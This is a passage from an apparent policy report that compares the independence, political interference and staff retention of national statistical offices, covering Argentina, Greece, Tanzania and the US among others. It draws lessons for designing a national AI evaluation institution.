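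Brazil's office, IBGE, has the strongest outside support of the ten. Over 80 years it has built ties with universities, the press, business and foreign statisticians, and any attempt to weaken it provokes a reaction. Political scientists call this "embedded autonomy", meaning that the office can resist ministers because it is well connected outside the government. These ties have also left some IBGE presidents without the power to make changes that staff and their allies opposed.

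Having users is not enough. Colombia has many capable economists outside government, but its statistical office, DANE, did little to organise them, and they played only a small part in the 2015 reform. Users also cannot stop a government that is willing to accept the consequences, as newspapers and opposition politicians found when Argentina's government interfered with the price index.

A powerful president can strengthen a statistical office faster than its users can. Ecuador's Rafael Correa, in office from 2007 to 2017, had been an academic researcher and knew how poor the country's data were. With oil money available, he backed the statistical institute, INEC, which expanded its work and put its databases online. In 2013 its head gained the rank of vice-minister. When oil prices fell and an election approached, Correa began to question INEC's employment indicators and the way it presented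 some results, and the central bank delayed politically sensitive figures. INEC kept control of its methods, but the timing of unfavorable results depended too much on who its director was.

An AI evaluation institution could look for users among hospitals, banks and ministries that buy AI systems. But it could not be as open as INEI. If it published all its test questions, developers could train models on them and the scores would no longer mean much. It would have to keep some questions secret and perhaps let a few trusted outsiders check them, as Peru's poverty commission checked INEI's work.

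### Central banks as rivals

A technically strong agency that needs good data can become a rival to the statistical office. During the Dominican Republic's economic crisis of the 1980s, the statistical office lost funding and credibility. The central bank could not work without reliable figures, so it took over statistics on production, the workforce and consumer prices. This made sense at the time, but it sidelined the office further.

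By the time the office had recovered, in the 2000s, the bank had reasons to keep the work. Each side backed its own bill to reorganise official statistics, and neither bill passed Congress. The central banks of El Salvador and Guatemala had similar reasons to fear a stronger statistical office, because their staff would have to give up work and budgets or move to an institution with lower pay. Bolivia and Peru did transfer the national accounts to their statistical offices in the 1980s. In Bolivia, the government had decided that the central bank should concentrate on inflation and monetary stability.

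The same could happen with AI. A central bank or telecoms regulator with good engineers may begin testing AI systems because nobody else in the country can. This would be useful, but it would help if a later law creating a national testing body specified which work will move to it and on what terms.

### Offices rebuilt after war

None of the ten Latin American offices had to start from nothing in recent decades. Liberia's office nearly did after the civil war ended in 2003, when even electricity and shelves were useful investments. The 2008 draft of the DFID study of aid to statistics, *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Paris Declaration* (Strode, MacAuslan and colleagues), drew on Liberia, Rwanda and Cambodia to advise countries emerging from conflict.

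Liberia's donors agreed on a plan with the government and moved quickly. They first supported a Demographic and Health Survey and then a survey based on a standard welfare questionnaire, both with strong outside help. A population census followed in 2008 and produced preliminary results within a few months. Humanitarian workers collected basic economic information, and regional bodies helped repair the consumer price index. Some donors working from outside the country duplicated one another's work.

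The consultants were critical of foreign-run surveys in general, but for countries with almost no statisticians they accepted them as a "kick-start", since the need for data is urgent and the office has few people to spare. They attached several pieces of advice:

- Hold a census early. It provides the list from which later surveys draw their samples, the population totals needed to calculate rates, and a basis for sharing money among districts. It also leaves the office with maps, equipment and experienced staff.
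- Reopen statistical training schools quickly, because some countries did so very late.
- Support the figures the government needs to run the economy, above all the price index.
- Use long-term advisers and partnerships with established offices, but do not overload a small staff.
- Agree at the planning stage who will have access to the data, because governments may treat them as sensitive after a war.

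Skills alone do not make data public. A Japanese aid project in Myanmar improved survey methods and database management, but its evaluators could not tell whether the minister would allow wider access to the statistical office's website.

Donors can also build something the state cannot afford to keep. In Liberia and Sierra Leone, information centres that had served humanitarian agencies during the wars remained afterwards to support the statistical offices. Their technical help was valuable, but their staff earned far more than civil servants, so the governments would have struggled to hire them.

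It is harder to establish how much of this lasted. The study ended in 2008, a hopeful time for Liberia, which had a new census and donors who were still engaged. The World Bank's 2013 review of its grant scheme describes Rwanda nineteen years after the 1994 genocide. By then ministries praised the statistical office's work, but the office still relied heavily on foreign consultants and the donors' common fund.

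The closest AI equivalent of an early census would be a register of the AI systems that public bodies already use. Without one, testers cannot know what share of those systems they have examined or choose a representative sample to test. Foreign teams could run the first few tests while local staff train, provided both sides agree when the local staff will take over.

### The choice of cases and a wider sample

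Most of the ten Latin American countries built or rebuilt their statistical offices during a period of state-led development, and all had universities and civil services of some kind. Because every country had these institutions, they cannot explain why some offices grew and others stayed weak, and the comparison gives little evidence of how much they mattered. A country without them might open its data as Peru did and find few researchers able to use it.

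Choosing cases by reputation creates a different problem, because people asked about a well-known success will readily find reasons for it. Strode and colleagues chose their case countries partly by perceived performance. Dargent and colleagues included weak offices, which helps. But one of their book's four authors had been vice-president of INEGI's first governing board and another had headed INEI, so each knew one of the better offices from the inside. The ideas that the book examined had also come from three of its ten countries, including Mexico and Colombia.

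Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of five factors. Even if each factor were either present or absent, there would be 2⁵ = 32 possible combinations, and ten countries can cover fewer than a third of them. Mexico had nearly all the helpful conditions, so we cannot tell from its history which of them were necessary.

A larger sample avoids some of these difficulties. *The Highways and Side Roads of Statistical Capacity Building*, a World Bank working paper by Lokshin, analyses 215 countries using components of the bank's Statistical Performance Indicator. It concludes that programmes to build statistical capacity should also strengthen and better monitor users' demand for data, which agrees with the Latin American findings. It also recommends closer coordination among donors and more learning between developing countries.

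The journal version, *The highways and side roads of statistical capacity building*, instead describes the recommendation as strengthening statistical systems' ability to respond to what users need. The two versions could lead to different budgets, since strengthening demand might mean training journalists and ministry analysts, while improving the response might mean better websites and faster releases.

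Country scores alone cannot show whether to build a good office or a base of demanding users first, because good offices attract users and demanding users push offices to improve. In Bolivia, the municipalities' need for population figures forced the office to improve. In Peru, INEI opened its databases first, and users followed.

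## Independence scores and cases of political interference

The World Bank's worldwide index and the Latin American scores assess several aspects of a statistical office, including its staff, methods and published data. The Ibrahim Index of African Governance, a regular comparison of how African countries are run, includes a narrower score for how free an office is to choose and publish its own figures.

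### Independence scores in Africa

An office earns points on three conditions:

1. It can collect the data it chooses.
2. It can publish them without clearance from any branch of government.
3. It has enough money to do both.

Around 2021, a quarter of African countries met none of these conditions and only five met more than half, according to a World Bank discussion of why so few statistical offices are independent. Devex's *Data gaps threaten achievement of development goals in Africa* reports that in an earlier round, only Mauritius had a perfect score and fifteen countries scored zero.

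The Mo Ibrahim Foundation (2023), which publishes the index, reports that the average score fell from 33.8 out of 100 in 2012 to 26.9 in 2021. Only seven of 54 countries improved over that time: Comoros, the Gambia, Morocco, Sierra Leone, Sudan, Uganda and Zimbabwe. Meanwhile, the average score for the coverage and openness of published data rose by 15.5 points, so African offices were putting more figures online while losing some of the freedom or money to decide which ones to publish.

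More recent results do not show whether independence has recovered. In the Mo Ibrahim Foundation's *2026 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2026), published in October, the indicator for the capacity of statistical systems gained ten points between 2016 and 2025. But according to the definitions in the foundation's *2022 Ibrahim Index of African Governance* (2022), this indicator combines the independence of the statistical office with data coverage, openness and the government's cyber security, so it can rise while independence falls. If independence, coverage and openness together, and cyber security each count for a third, a fall of 6.9 points in independence and a rise of 15.5 in coverage and openness would raise the indicator by (15.5 − 6.9) / 3, or about 2.9 points, with no change in cyber security.

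The independence score can also mislead. Because funding is one of the conditions it measures, an office can lose points when a donor leaves, even if no minister has interfered. Aid for data and statistics in Africa fell from $149.3 million in 2018 to $77.2 million in 2021, which may explain part of the decline in the score. The score also relies on expert opinion. The African Institute for Development Policy, which supplies data for the index, told the Mo Ibrahim Foundation that in restrictive countries it struggles to find experts willing to speak, because they fear the consequences. If the most critical experts stay silent, the most repressive countries may score too high.

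### Independence and the quality of statistics

World Bank staff plotted the African independence scores against the bank's Statistical Performance Index and found that countries with more independent offices tended to have better statistics. The chart covers only African countries, according to the notes in opendata.am's *Figure 2.9 Data* (2023). A second chart plots the index against press freedom for all countries with data. The staff say causation is difficult to establish, but they think the pattern suggests that independence improves data.

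Wealth and political freedom are alternative explanations. A rich country can afford good surveys, and a free one is less likely to pressure its statisticians, so the two scores would rise together even if neither affected the other. In *Social and political foundations and conditions for a robust statistical governance*, Radermacher (2026) compared the bank's index with a measure of academic freedom in 80 economies and found a correlation of about 0.65, so differences in academic freedom go with about 42% of the variation in statistical performance. China, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Iran all combine strong statistics with little academic freedom. Radermacher, a former head of Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, made these charts with the AI model Claude and calls them first steps. They need checking, since the slides count nine countries without a law that meets the UN principles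 but name only seven.

Some of the correlation among African countries is built into the scores, because funding is one of the three conditions for independence and also pays for better data. The two scores also cover slightly different things. The World Bank's *Measuring the Statistical Performance of Countries* explains that the bank's index covers the whole national statistical system. A strong central bank can therefore raise the score of a country with a weak statistical office. Causation may also run the other way, from a strong office to independence, as in Mexico, whose institute was strong before it became autonomous.

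The African trend from 2012 to 2021 is also weak evidence against the simple claim that independence improves data, since average independence fell while published data improved. But the data might have improved faster with more independence. A better test would be to track countries through a change in their statistics law and compare them with similar neighbours whose laws stayed the same.

### The price of distance from power

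Independence for central banks is now widely accepted, but statistical offices have not had the same success. One reason, according to the World Bank discussion, is that the IMF spent years urging governments to free their central banks, and no organisation has done quite the same for statistics. Another is that a government cannot do without the money its central bank issues, but it can ignore its statistical office and cut the budget. One chief statistician described the problem as "how to keep an arm's length from the hand that feeds us". An office that keeps well away from the finance ministry and the president may be independent, but its work may go unread.

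Krätke and Byiers (2014), in *The Political Economy of Official Statistics*, describe how this becomes a vicious cycle in sub-Saharan Africa. Policymakers get little use from poor figures, so they spend less on them, and the figures get worse. The paper cites a Nigerian census whose results the country did not accept until eight years later. An office in that position gains little from a legal right to publish.

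The bank's staff reply with three arguments. The first is that independent offices produce better data, which even a government that wants to hide some figures needs for the rest of its work. This argument is only as strong as the correlational evidence above.

Their second argument is that openness makes borrowing cheaper. In one study they cite, African countries would save 4.87 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) on their government bonds if they matched the more transparent upper-middle-income countries. That is $487,000 a year on $1 billion of borrowing, which would help pay for a survey but is unlikely to sway a finance minister who fears an embarrassing inflation figure.

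The third argument is that somebody else will expose bad performance anyway. An independent office at least gives ministers notice of a release and explains the assumptions behind it, which a campaign group may not do. The argument holds only where outsiders can publish safely. The governments of Argentina and Tanzania threatened or punished people who published unofficial figures.

Dividing up the decisions does more to solve the problem. Prévost (2019), in *Measuring the formal and informal independence of National Statistical Offices*, built a scale for scoring the statistics laws of 35 OECD countries. If the office and the government share the choice of what data to collect, the law earns half marks on that item, because outside input can make the data more useful. If they share control of methods, the law earns nothing on that item, because this makes interference easier. Under such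 a division, ministers could ask for a measure of youth unemployment but could not decide who counts as unemployed. Similarly, a health ministry might choose which chatbots an AI evaluation institution tests first, while the testers alone decide how to score them.

Ministers can still choose not to ask about a subject at all. In the United States, some people believed that the agriculture secretary tried to move the department's economic research service closer to the secretary's office so that it would study farm production more and food security less. In *What Protects the Autonomy of the Federal Statistical Agencies?*, Citro, Auerbach and colleagues (2022) use this example to show that interference can affect which data exist as well as what they show, but they accept that a taxpayer-funded agency must answer to elected officials.

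### Argentina's price index

Argentina's statistical institute, INDEC, belongs to the economy ministry. In January 2007 the commerce secretary, Guillermo Moreno, demanded to know which shops supplied prices for the consumer price index. Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the index, refused because the statistics law kept that information confidential. The government replaced her, and officials close to Moreno took over the index.

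From 2007 to 2012, official inflation stayed between about 7% and 11% a year, while private economists and several provincial statistical offices usually measured around twice as much. The lower figure saved the government money, because it had issued bonds whose payments rose with the official index. In 2011 it fined private consultancies for publishing their own estimates. Opposition members of Congress, whom it could not fine, began publishing an average of the consultancies' figures each month.

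In February 2013 the IMF censured Argentina for its inaccurate data, the first time it had done this to any country. The government introduced a new index the following year, but thorough repair began only after it lost power in December 2015. The new managers suspended the index and referred users to the indices of San Luis province and the city of Buenos Aires while they rebuilt it. They published the rebuilt index in June 2016, and the IMF lifted its censure that November.

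The confidentiality rule failed because the government could remove the official who enforced it. Price data survived in places that the national government did not control, so the new managers had figures to use while they made repairs. The outside figures and the IMF's censure were not enough to end the manipulation without an election, which came nearly nine years after Bevacqua's removal.

The repair also left the institute within the economy ministry. In February 2026 its director, Marco Lavagna, resigned after the government postponed an updated price index. Postponing an index is much less serious than falsifying a figure, but it shows that the timing of a sensitive statistic still depended on ministers.

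### The prosecution of Greece's chief statistician

Before 2010 the Greek statistical service was a unit of the finance ministry but, as Prévost notes, had no power to demand crucial data from it. The debt figures it published appear to have been deliberately misleading about the country's finances. After the scandal broke, parliament created an independent office that answered to parliament. Andreas Georgiou, who had spent two decades at the IMF, became its head in August 2010.

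That November the office reported that the 2009 deficit was 15.4% of GDP, up from the 13.6% published in April. Eurostat, which checks the debt and deficit figures of EU members, accepted the result. Some members of the office's board wanted to vote on the figures before they went to Eurostat, and Georgiou refused. The European code of practice for statistics makes the head of an office solely responsible for deciding methods and releases, and a vote on a deficit figure would have let board members negotiate over it.

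One board member accused him of inflating the deficit to justify harsh austerity measures. In 2013 prosecutors charged him with damaging the state, which could carry a life sentence. Judges dropped the case more than once, and higher courts revived it, until it ended in 2019. In 2017 an appeal court gave him a two-year suspended sentence on a separate charge of breach of duty, because he had not put the figures to the board. Greece's supreme court upheld the conviction in 2018. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial, because the supreme court had not explained why it refused to refer a question in the case to the EU's top court.

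The deficit figures stood throughout. Eurostat continued to accept them, and Greece could not have withdrawn them without losing credibility with the lenders it depended on. Georgiou had no such protection, and although he served his full five-year term, his refusal to let the board vote on the figures exposed him to years of trials. His successors will know what happened to him.

### Tanzania's law on publishing statistics

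The 2008 study by DFID's consultants counted Tanzania's statistical office among the successes. In September 2018, parliament amended the Statistics Act to require people to obtain the office's approval before publishing statistics and to forbid them from publishing figures that discredited official ones. Offenders faced a fine, at least three years in prison, or both.

The change came two months after Twaweza, a Tanzanian research organisation, published a poll showing that approval of President John Magufuli had fallen from 96% to 55% in two years. Under the law, the government could stop outsiders from contradicting what the office published, so it did not need to alter any official figure to benefit. The law was also bad for the office, whose staff would have had to act as censors and would have lost the critics who help find mistakes.

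The World Bank, which had financed the office, said it was deeply concerned and was discussing with the government whether more support was appropriate. In June 2019 parliament amended the act again and removed the threat of prison for publishing independent statistics. Given the timing, the bank's objections probably played a part, though Tanzanian and foreign campaigners had also objected.

Parliament offered no protection here, since it had passed the 2018 amendment itself. Foreign funding seems to have offered more, which is a problem for a country that wants its institution to outlive its donors. Tanzania also gives a reason to doubt Prévost's decision to leave many developing countries off his scale on the ground that independence becomes irrelevant where statistical capacity is so weak. In 2018 Tanzania still had a good deal of statistical capacity to build, yet its government already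 thought independent figures were worth suppressing.

### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Revisions are routine because some employers respond late, but this one was unusually large. President Donald Trump alleged without evidence that the figures were rigged and dismissed the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day.

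The Senate had confirmed her in January 2024 for a four-year term. The law that sets the term also lets the president end it early without giving a reason, so the dismissal was legal without any new legislation. Earlier presidents had rarely wanted to use this power against a statistician, though Citro and colleagues recall that the Nixon administration retaliated against the bureau's staff because Nixon disliked the unemployment figures.

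A 2022 review of the 13 main US statistical agencies warned that their protections against political interference were weak, and events three years later supported the warning. Only four of the agencies had protections in laws of their own. The labour statistics bureau was not among them and depended on general rules, many of them too vague to enforce. Several of the reviewers had run these agencies, including Erica Groshen, a former labour statistics commissioner, so they had an interest in stronger protections.

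McEntarfer's deputy, a career official, took over, and the bureau published its next report on schedule on 5 September. It showed a gain of only 22,000 jobs in August and revised the June figure to a loss. Career staff compile the estimates, and the commissioner sees them only when they are finished, so replacing the commissioner does not change the figures. The Senate also had some influence over who replaced her. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the bureau from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, but the White House withdrew the nomination at the end of September.

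The dismissal may harm the data later. Citro and colleagues describe a cycle in which people who distrust an agency become less willing to answer its surveys, which makes the data worse. If employers come to believe the job figures are political, the figures could become less accurate even if nobody tampers with them.

### Comparing the legal devices

Prévost's scale is a convenient list of what a statistics law can contain. A law can earn up to 100 points.

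| Provision | Points |
|---|---|
| The law mentions independence, or a related idea such as impartiality | 10 for one mention, 15 for more |
| Position of the office | 0 inside a ministry; 5 under a minister but outside the ministry; 10 under the head of government; 15 if it answers to parliament |
| The chief statistician: open competition, technical requirements, fixed term, stated grounds for dismissal | 5 each |
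| The office alone controls operations, methods, the choice of data, and release | 5 each, or 2.5 if it shares the choice of data |
| Right to obtain other agencies' data | 7.5 if limited, 15 if extensive |
| Statistical council: its powers, the choice of its members, its duty to report | up to 5 each |

A second scale covers habits that the law generally does not protect, such as following a code of practice and announcing release dates in advance.

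The length of a fixed term and the grounds for ending it are scored separately, and the American case shows that a fixed term gives little protection without limits on dismissal. A good law would allow dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity and make the government give its reasons to a court or to parliament. The Greek case suggests adding protection from prosecution for professional decisions made in good faith, and continuing it after the term ends.

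A release calendar protects the timing of a result but not its content. The American bureau kept to its calendar in September 2025, which made its independence easier to believe. But Argentina's institute also kept publishing its price index regularly while the figures were false. Checking the content requires the kind of openness that Peru's institute adopted after 2000.

Greece's statistical office answered to parliament and had a board, which would have raised its independence score. But a court later convicted its chief statistician on the basis of the board's claim that it had a right to vote on the figures. A safer law would let the board supervise the budget and work programme but give it no say over results. Advisory boards are easier to ignore or close. In early 2025, the US administration disbanded the committee of outside experts that advised its economic statistics agencies.

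The scale has no separate item for who hires and moves staff below the chief, although the Argentine takeover of the price index began with a staffing decision at that level. Citro and colleagues use a government definition of professional autonomy that includes choosing staff. They also report that the US Department of Agriculture's Economic Research Service lost two-thirds of its staff after a rushed move to Kansas City in 2019. A minister who cannot dismiss statisticians may still be able to relocate them, so a law could require the chief's consent for relocations.

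African governments have long promised better laws. Krätke and Byiers recount that a plan agreed in Addis Ababa in 1990 included autonomy for statistical offices. An evaluation in 2001 concluded that governments had lacked commitment and that the offices had largely stayed on the margins of policy. In 2023 an adviser at PARIS21, a partnership that supports statistics in developing countries, told the Mo Ibrahim Foundation that most African countries had revised their laws to reflect international principles but were not applying them effectively. D'Alessandro (2024), in *Official Statistics*, finds instead that many of the laws are still out of date, and calls independence a continuous struggle.

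A government can get credit for a statistics law it ignores. The UN counts countries whose statistics law complies with its principles, but it relies on reports from national statistical authorities. Radermacher points out that China, Russia and Saudi Arabia all count as compliant.

The four governments got round their laws in different ways. Argentina's government removed the person enforcing the law, Tanzania's had parliament rewrite it, Trump used a power the law already gave him, and Greek prosecutors used the law against the chief statistician. Each time, the damage was limited by an institution or group that the government could not easily dismiss or silence, such as a provincial statistical office, Eurostat, a lender or a large body of career staff.

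A new AI evaluation institution would have few career staff, and no international body has a duty like Eurostat's to check its results. Its testers could, for example, agree in advance with those in a neighbouring country to rerun a sample of each other's tests, publish whatever they find, and keep copies of each other's finished reports. A ministry that wanted to suppress a report, as has happened to audits of AI systems, would then have to persuade a foreign government's testers as well as its own.

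## Staff surveys and training records on brain drain

A statistical office can be safe from ministers and still decline because its trained staff keep leaving. For a long time the evidence on this came mostly from interviews. Then, between November 2021 and July 2022, researchers working with the Inter-American Development Bank surveyed the staff of 14 statistical offices in Latin America and the Caribbean, including eight of the ten that Dargent and colleagues had compared a few years earlier. *Making National Statistical Offices Work Better* (Mejía Guerra, Schuster and colleagues, 2023) reports the answers of 13,300 employees, from managers to field interviewers.

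### Skills, pay and plans to stay

The survey included a short quiz for employees whose jobs involve statistics, with one question each on survey sampling, descriptive statistics, probability and arithmetic. Half of those who took it got at least two of the four right. About two-thirds answered the sampling question correctly, but only 15% got the arithmetic question right. The share who got two or more right ranged from 36% in the weakest office to 60% in the strongest.

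The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes better data, published a summary that links these skills to the quality of a country's figures. Across the 14 offices, quiz results had a correlation of 0.36 with the World Bank's score for statistical performance, but with so few offices, a correlation below about 0.53 could easily be due to chance. The bank's score correlated more strongly with how well an office recruits, at 0.62, though this may be because richer countries do better on both. Employees hired through more merit-based selection also tended to do better on the quiz. Only 34% of staff in statistical jobs said that anyone had checked their skills in methods or programming before hiring them, and 27% of all staff said that friends, relatives or politicians had helped them get their first job in the office.

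Staff rated pay lowest of anything in the survey. Only 21% were satisfied with their salary, and 24% thought it was enough to maintain their household. Both shares are about half those in a similar survey of central government employees in general. But only 25% agreed that they could easily find a better-paid job in a private firm, while 39% disagreed, so many may feel underpaid without having a better job to move to. Staff who rated their pay higher were also more likely to want to stay. This suggests that pay affects retention, though people who like their employer may also rate their pay more favorably.

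Only 46% of staff wanted to spend the rest of their career in the office. Younger professionals did better on the quiz than their older colleagues but were less satisfied and less inclined to stay, so the offices risk losing the people they most need to keep. Job insecurity probably adds to this risk, since 47% of staff had temporary contracts and 37% said that a change of government affected their job security.

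These are the views of people who had not left. On average, 45% of each office's staff replied, and in one country only 22% did. Employees had worked in their office for 11.4 years on average, which suggests that many people who doubt they will stay for life still stay a long time.

### Where leavers go

A survey of current staff misses people who have already left. Interviews can show where they go, but not how many go to each place. Strode and colleagues heard in 2008 that donors and non-governmental organisations were competing for statisticians, and that demand from international organisations had grown since about 2000. In *Statistics for the Malawi Growth and Development Strategy* (2014), Lundgren, Mataya and Wirth-Bauer found that international organisations and private firms could offer higher pay than Malawi's statistical office. In Peru, young professionals also left for other parts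 of the state. Donors may therefore be hiring away the statisticians who would have analysed the surveys they fund.

Statistical offices can also lose staff time to fieldwork. In Malawi, a week of daily allowances for fieldwork was worth as much as a month's salary, although some of the money had to cover food and lodging. Staff volunteered for field trips, and data cleaning and analysis suffered while they were away. Lundgren and colleagues blamed the way the office organised its work more than any preference for fieldwork. They also saw a benefit in fieldwork, since people who have collected data understand it better when they analyse it.

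Replacing someone who left for good took up to a year. The office could not recruit directly and had to go through the government's central system.

### The arithmetic of turnover

Suppose an office hires h people at the start of each year and loses a fraction a of its staff during the year. Just after the yearly intake, it has h new people, h(1−a) from the previous year's intake, h(1−a)² from the one before, and so on, for a total of h/a. Leaving out the two newest intakes gives h(1−a)²/a staff with at least two full years' service. Two years is a rough guess at how long a new statistician or AI tester needs before working without close supervision.

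| Yearly loss | Staff, with 4 hires a year | Of these, with at least 2 years' service | Hires a year needed to keep 9 such staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 50 | 42 | 1 |
| 25% | 16 | 9 | 4 |
| 40% | 10 | about 4 | 10 |

The 8% row is an estimate for the Latin American offices. If an office stays the same size and everyone is equally likely to leave, the average length of service is (1−a)/a years, where a is the share of staff who leave each year. An average of 11.4 years therefore implies that about 8% leave each year. Actual rates probably vary among staff, because temporary staff leave often while some permanent staff stay for decades.

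An office that loses 40% of its staff a year can keep nine experienced people only by hiring ten people every year. It would then have 25 staff, 16 of them still learning, and the other nine would spend much of their time teaching them.

Slow recruitment makes this worse. If an office has 20 posts, loses 25% of its staff a year and takes a year to fill each vacancy, four of its posts will usually be empty.

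The total also depends on who leaves. Suppose 40% of staff leave in each of their first two years, but only 15% a year leave after that. Four hires a year would still give the office 16 staff, nine or ten of whom would have completed two years. An office with little money for pay rises can therefore lose many beginners and survive if it keeps those who stay past their second year.

### Regional schools and degree training

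French-speaking Africa had the better supply of new statisticians in 2008. Students from several countries sat a tough entrance exam for degree-level schools in Abidjan, Yaoundé and Dakar, which France and the European Union subsidised heavily. Strode and colleagues cite evaluations showing that most graduates joined their own country's statistical system, though some later left for more interesting work. As a result, Niger, for example, had plenty of professional statisticians.

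Brain drain affected the schools too. They paid too little to attract African teachers, so many were French technical assistants. Students from the host countries also took more than their share of the places, partly because a country with many applicants can organise classes to prepare for the exam.

Donors had cut back on degree sponsorship in English-speaking Africa. In the early 1990s the British aid agency paid for many junior statistical staff to take degrees, including in Zambia, but it later stopped, reportedly because of worries that graduates would leave. Records are scarce, but most of the Zambian graduates who had survived the AIDS epidemic still seemed to be working in statistics in 2008, at home or in the region. Strode and colleagues called the cut short-sighted. They met one officer who had earned a distinction in a regional diploma in 1995 and was still hoping for someone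 to sponsor his degree. His manager said he was unlikely ever to be promoted without a degree.

Scholarships may also help to keep people. Junior professionals in Zambia valued training at least as highly as salary and allowances.

### Workshops, advisers and twinning

Short workshops are easy to organise and count. Britain's Office for National Statistics (2025) trained 1,127 people through its aid programme in 2024/25, and 97% of them rated the training useful. That rating measures satisfaction, not whether people went on to use the training. Strode and colleagues found little evidence that workshops improved skills, although workshops did help to introduce new ideas or refine what people already knew. One interviewee said that "workshops tell you what to do, but not how to do it".

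In *Sustainable statistical training programs at National Statistical Offices*, Roll-Hansen and Rustenbach looked at training in 15 countries and at seven regional organisations, and found few programmes that evaluated whether courses had changed how staff produced statistics. Managers in weaker offices often chose courses because they were available, and cut training when money was tight. Roll-Hansen and Rustenbach suggest choosing one participant from each course to teach it next time, and giving that person extra training for the role.

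Training can fall short even when funding is available. In Malawi, the statistical office was on course to use only 34% of the Norwegian budget for its statistical school because teachers and students were too busy with other work.

Long-term support on the job has a better record. Strode and colleagues concluded that lasting improvements came when advisers or a twinned office worked beside statisticians who already had good basic training. Malawi's office had worked with Statistics Norway since 2003, and ten years later its staff could produce their figures with little outside help. Staff complained that some advisers' visits were too short. The eight visits in the project's latest phase averaged about eleven working days, and Lundgren and colleagues suggested stays of two to six months.

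Progress also seems to build on earlier progress. Sida evaluated the fourth phase of a partnership between the Serbian and Swedish statistical offices and found the clearest gains in areas where work had started in previous phases, though the project missed some of its objectives.

Mozambique's statistical office had Scandinavian help for more than two decades. According to Carlsson's *Final Mission Report* (2017), the Swedish and Norwegian statistical offices began a five-year twinning project there in 1998, and Denmark joined them in 2003. From 2008 the Mozambican office hired the Scandinavian advisers itself, with money from a common fund, and the advisers phased out their work between 2013 and 2017. Carlsson was a resident adviser for the last 12 of those years, so he was partly assessing his own work.

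Outside reviewers also thought the approach had succeeded, within limits. *Review of Scandinavian Assistance to the statistical bureau in Mozambique (INE)*, from the Norwegian research institute CMI, found that the office had achieved much from a low starting point but would probably need foreign support for the foreseeable future. *Statistikmyndigheten INE 2016-2019*, a results note on the Swedish government's aid website, Openaid, described the office as independent and strong and called the common fund crucial to this. The office's skills had improved a great deal, but Sweden was still paying into the fund at the time, so no one could yet tell whether the office would last without donors.

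Gains faded sooner in the Pacific. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade reports on a review of 33 documents about statistical aid there, which cautiously concluded that most of the aid worked at first but brought limited lasting benefit. The reviewers blamed weak political demand, staffing and management problems that the projects ignored, and a lack of follow-up training. They recommended teaching basic computer skills before more advanced statistics, since local trainers can teach those skills cheaply.

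### Salary top-ups and agency status

Donors can raise pay faster than governments can. In Cambodia, several donors paid salary top-ups (additions to a civil servant's normal pay) without coordinating the amounts, which distorted the statistical office's priorities. The top-ups didn't solve the underlying problem either, as FCG's *Mid-term Review of Support to Institutional Capacity Building*, which covers a project from 2012 to 2015, still found that low local salaries were a major issue.

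Strode and colleagues thought top-ups could work if everyone received them, but doubted the payments could last. The arithmetic supports their doubts. Suppose a top-up cuts yearly losses from 40% to 25%, so that an office with four hires a year builds up nine experienced staff. If the donor then leaves and losses return to 40%, the office will have fewer than six two years later.

Niger raised pay as part of a wider reform, and Strode and colleagues report that the reforms stopped a brain drain. Better management may also have helped. People still worried about whether the higher pay would continue.

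Making a statistical office a semi-autonomous agency, outside the ordinary civil service, can let its managers set their own pay scale. But the government usually still pays the wages, and Strode and colleagues found that salaries had stayed low at many of these agencies. In Burkina Faso, staff performance reportedly didn't change after the reform. Liberia changed its law soon after its war, but the expected improvements did not follow.

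Agency status is more useful for hiring and promotion. Managers who can recruit directly don't have to wait a year for a central office to fill a vacancy. Some reformed offices have also cut large numbers of unproductive staff, which frees money for those who remain. A new institution would gain less from the freedom to cut staff, because it has no existing staff.

### Pay and retention for AI testers

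AI testers would probably be harder to keep than statisticians. According to figures in *Regulating AI Agents*, the lowest pay for policy and legal officers at leading AI companies in Europe is about 1.8 times the highest at the EU's AI Office, and few low-income countries could match the AI Office's pay. The gap is probably wider for engineers who can test models.

AI testers' skills are also easier to transfer. A statistician who knows how a country's farmers report their harvests has few possible employers, but someone who can write and run tests of a language model can do much the same work anywhere. In the Latin American survey, only a quarter of statistical staff thought they could easily earn more in a private firm. The share would probably be much higher among good AI testers, so a planner should look at the 25% and 40% rows of the table rather than count on 8%.

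Public institutions in Africa, South Asia and Latin America can lose AI researchers who never emigrate. A foreign company can hire an engineer in Kampala, Dhaka or Bogotá to work from home, and the loss will not appear in any migration figures.

Remote work can also help the institution. Almost half of the Latin American statistical staff surveyed during the pandemic were working remotely at least part of the time, and 78% wanted to do so afterwards. Among those who worked remotely, 65% thought they were as productive as in the office. A testing body could offer remote work at little cost, and could keep staff who move to another city or abroad.

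Pay supplements from AI companies would create a conflict of interest that statistical offices seldom face. A donor that supplements a statistician's pay may influence which surveys the office runs, but an AI company that supplemented a tester's pay would be paying someone to judge its own product. An AI evaluation institution would have to refuse such money, even if its staff were leaving to work for that company.

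### What emigrants give back

Some people argue that emigration also benefits the home country. Those who leave send money back, pass on what they have learned and put former colleagues in touch with experts abroad. The prospect of a good job elsewhere may also attract more students to the field, and some of them will stay.

The record on statisticians gives this view some support. The Zambian graduates who moved within the region still worked in statistics, and some of their work was probably useful to Zambia. Lundgren and colleagues thought that a professional institution in Malawi could manage with lower salaries if staff gained training and experience for later careers. An office known as a good place to start a career may always have enough applicants.

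But emigration can benefit the country and still harm the office. The money emigrants send home goes to their families and does not pay for surveys or chatbot tests. An office that accepts high turnover also has to recruit and train far more people, ten a year instead of four in the earlier example, which is hard if each appointment takes a year. Contacts abroad are useful only if someone at home can act on their advice. In 2008, Strode and colleagues heard that Mali's statistical office had few if any qualified statisticians left, and an office in that state could do little with such advice.

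Schemes to bring emigrants back, or to use their help from a distance, should therefore copy the longer forms of support. An emigrant who spends a few hours every week reviewing the same colleagues' test designs, for several years, provides something closer to twinning, while a week's visit to give a lecture is more like a workshop. The institution could also give staff who go abroad a few years' leave with a right to return to their posts. Those who go to work for AI companies would have to stay out of any test of their employer's models, which would exclude some of the most knowledgeable people where they could help most.

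## Histories of imported and home-grown statistical methods

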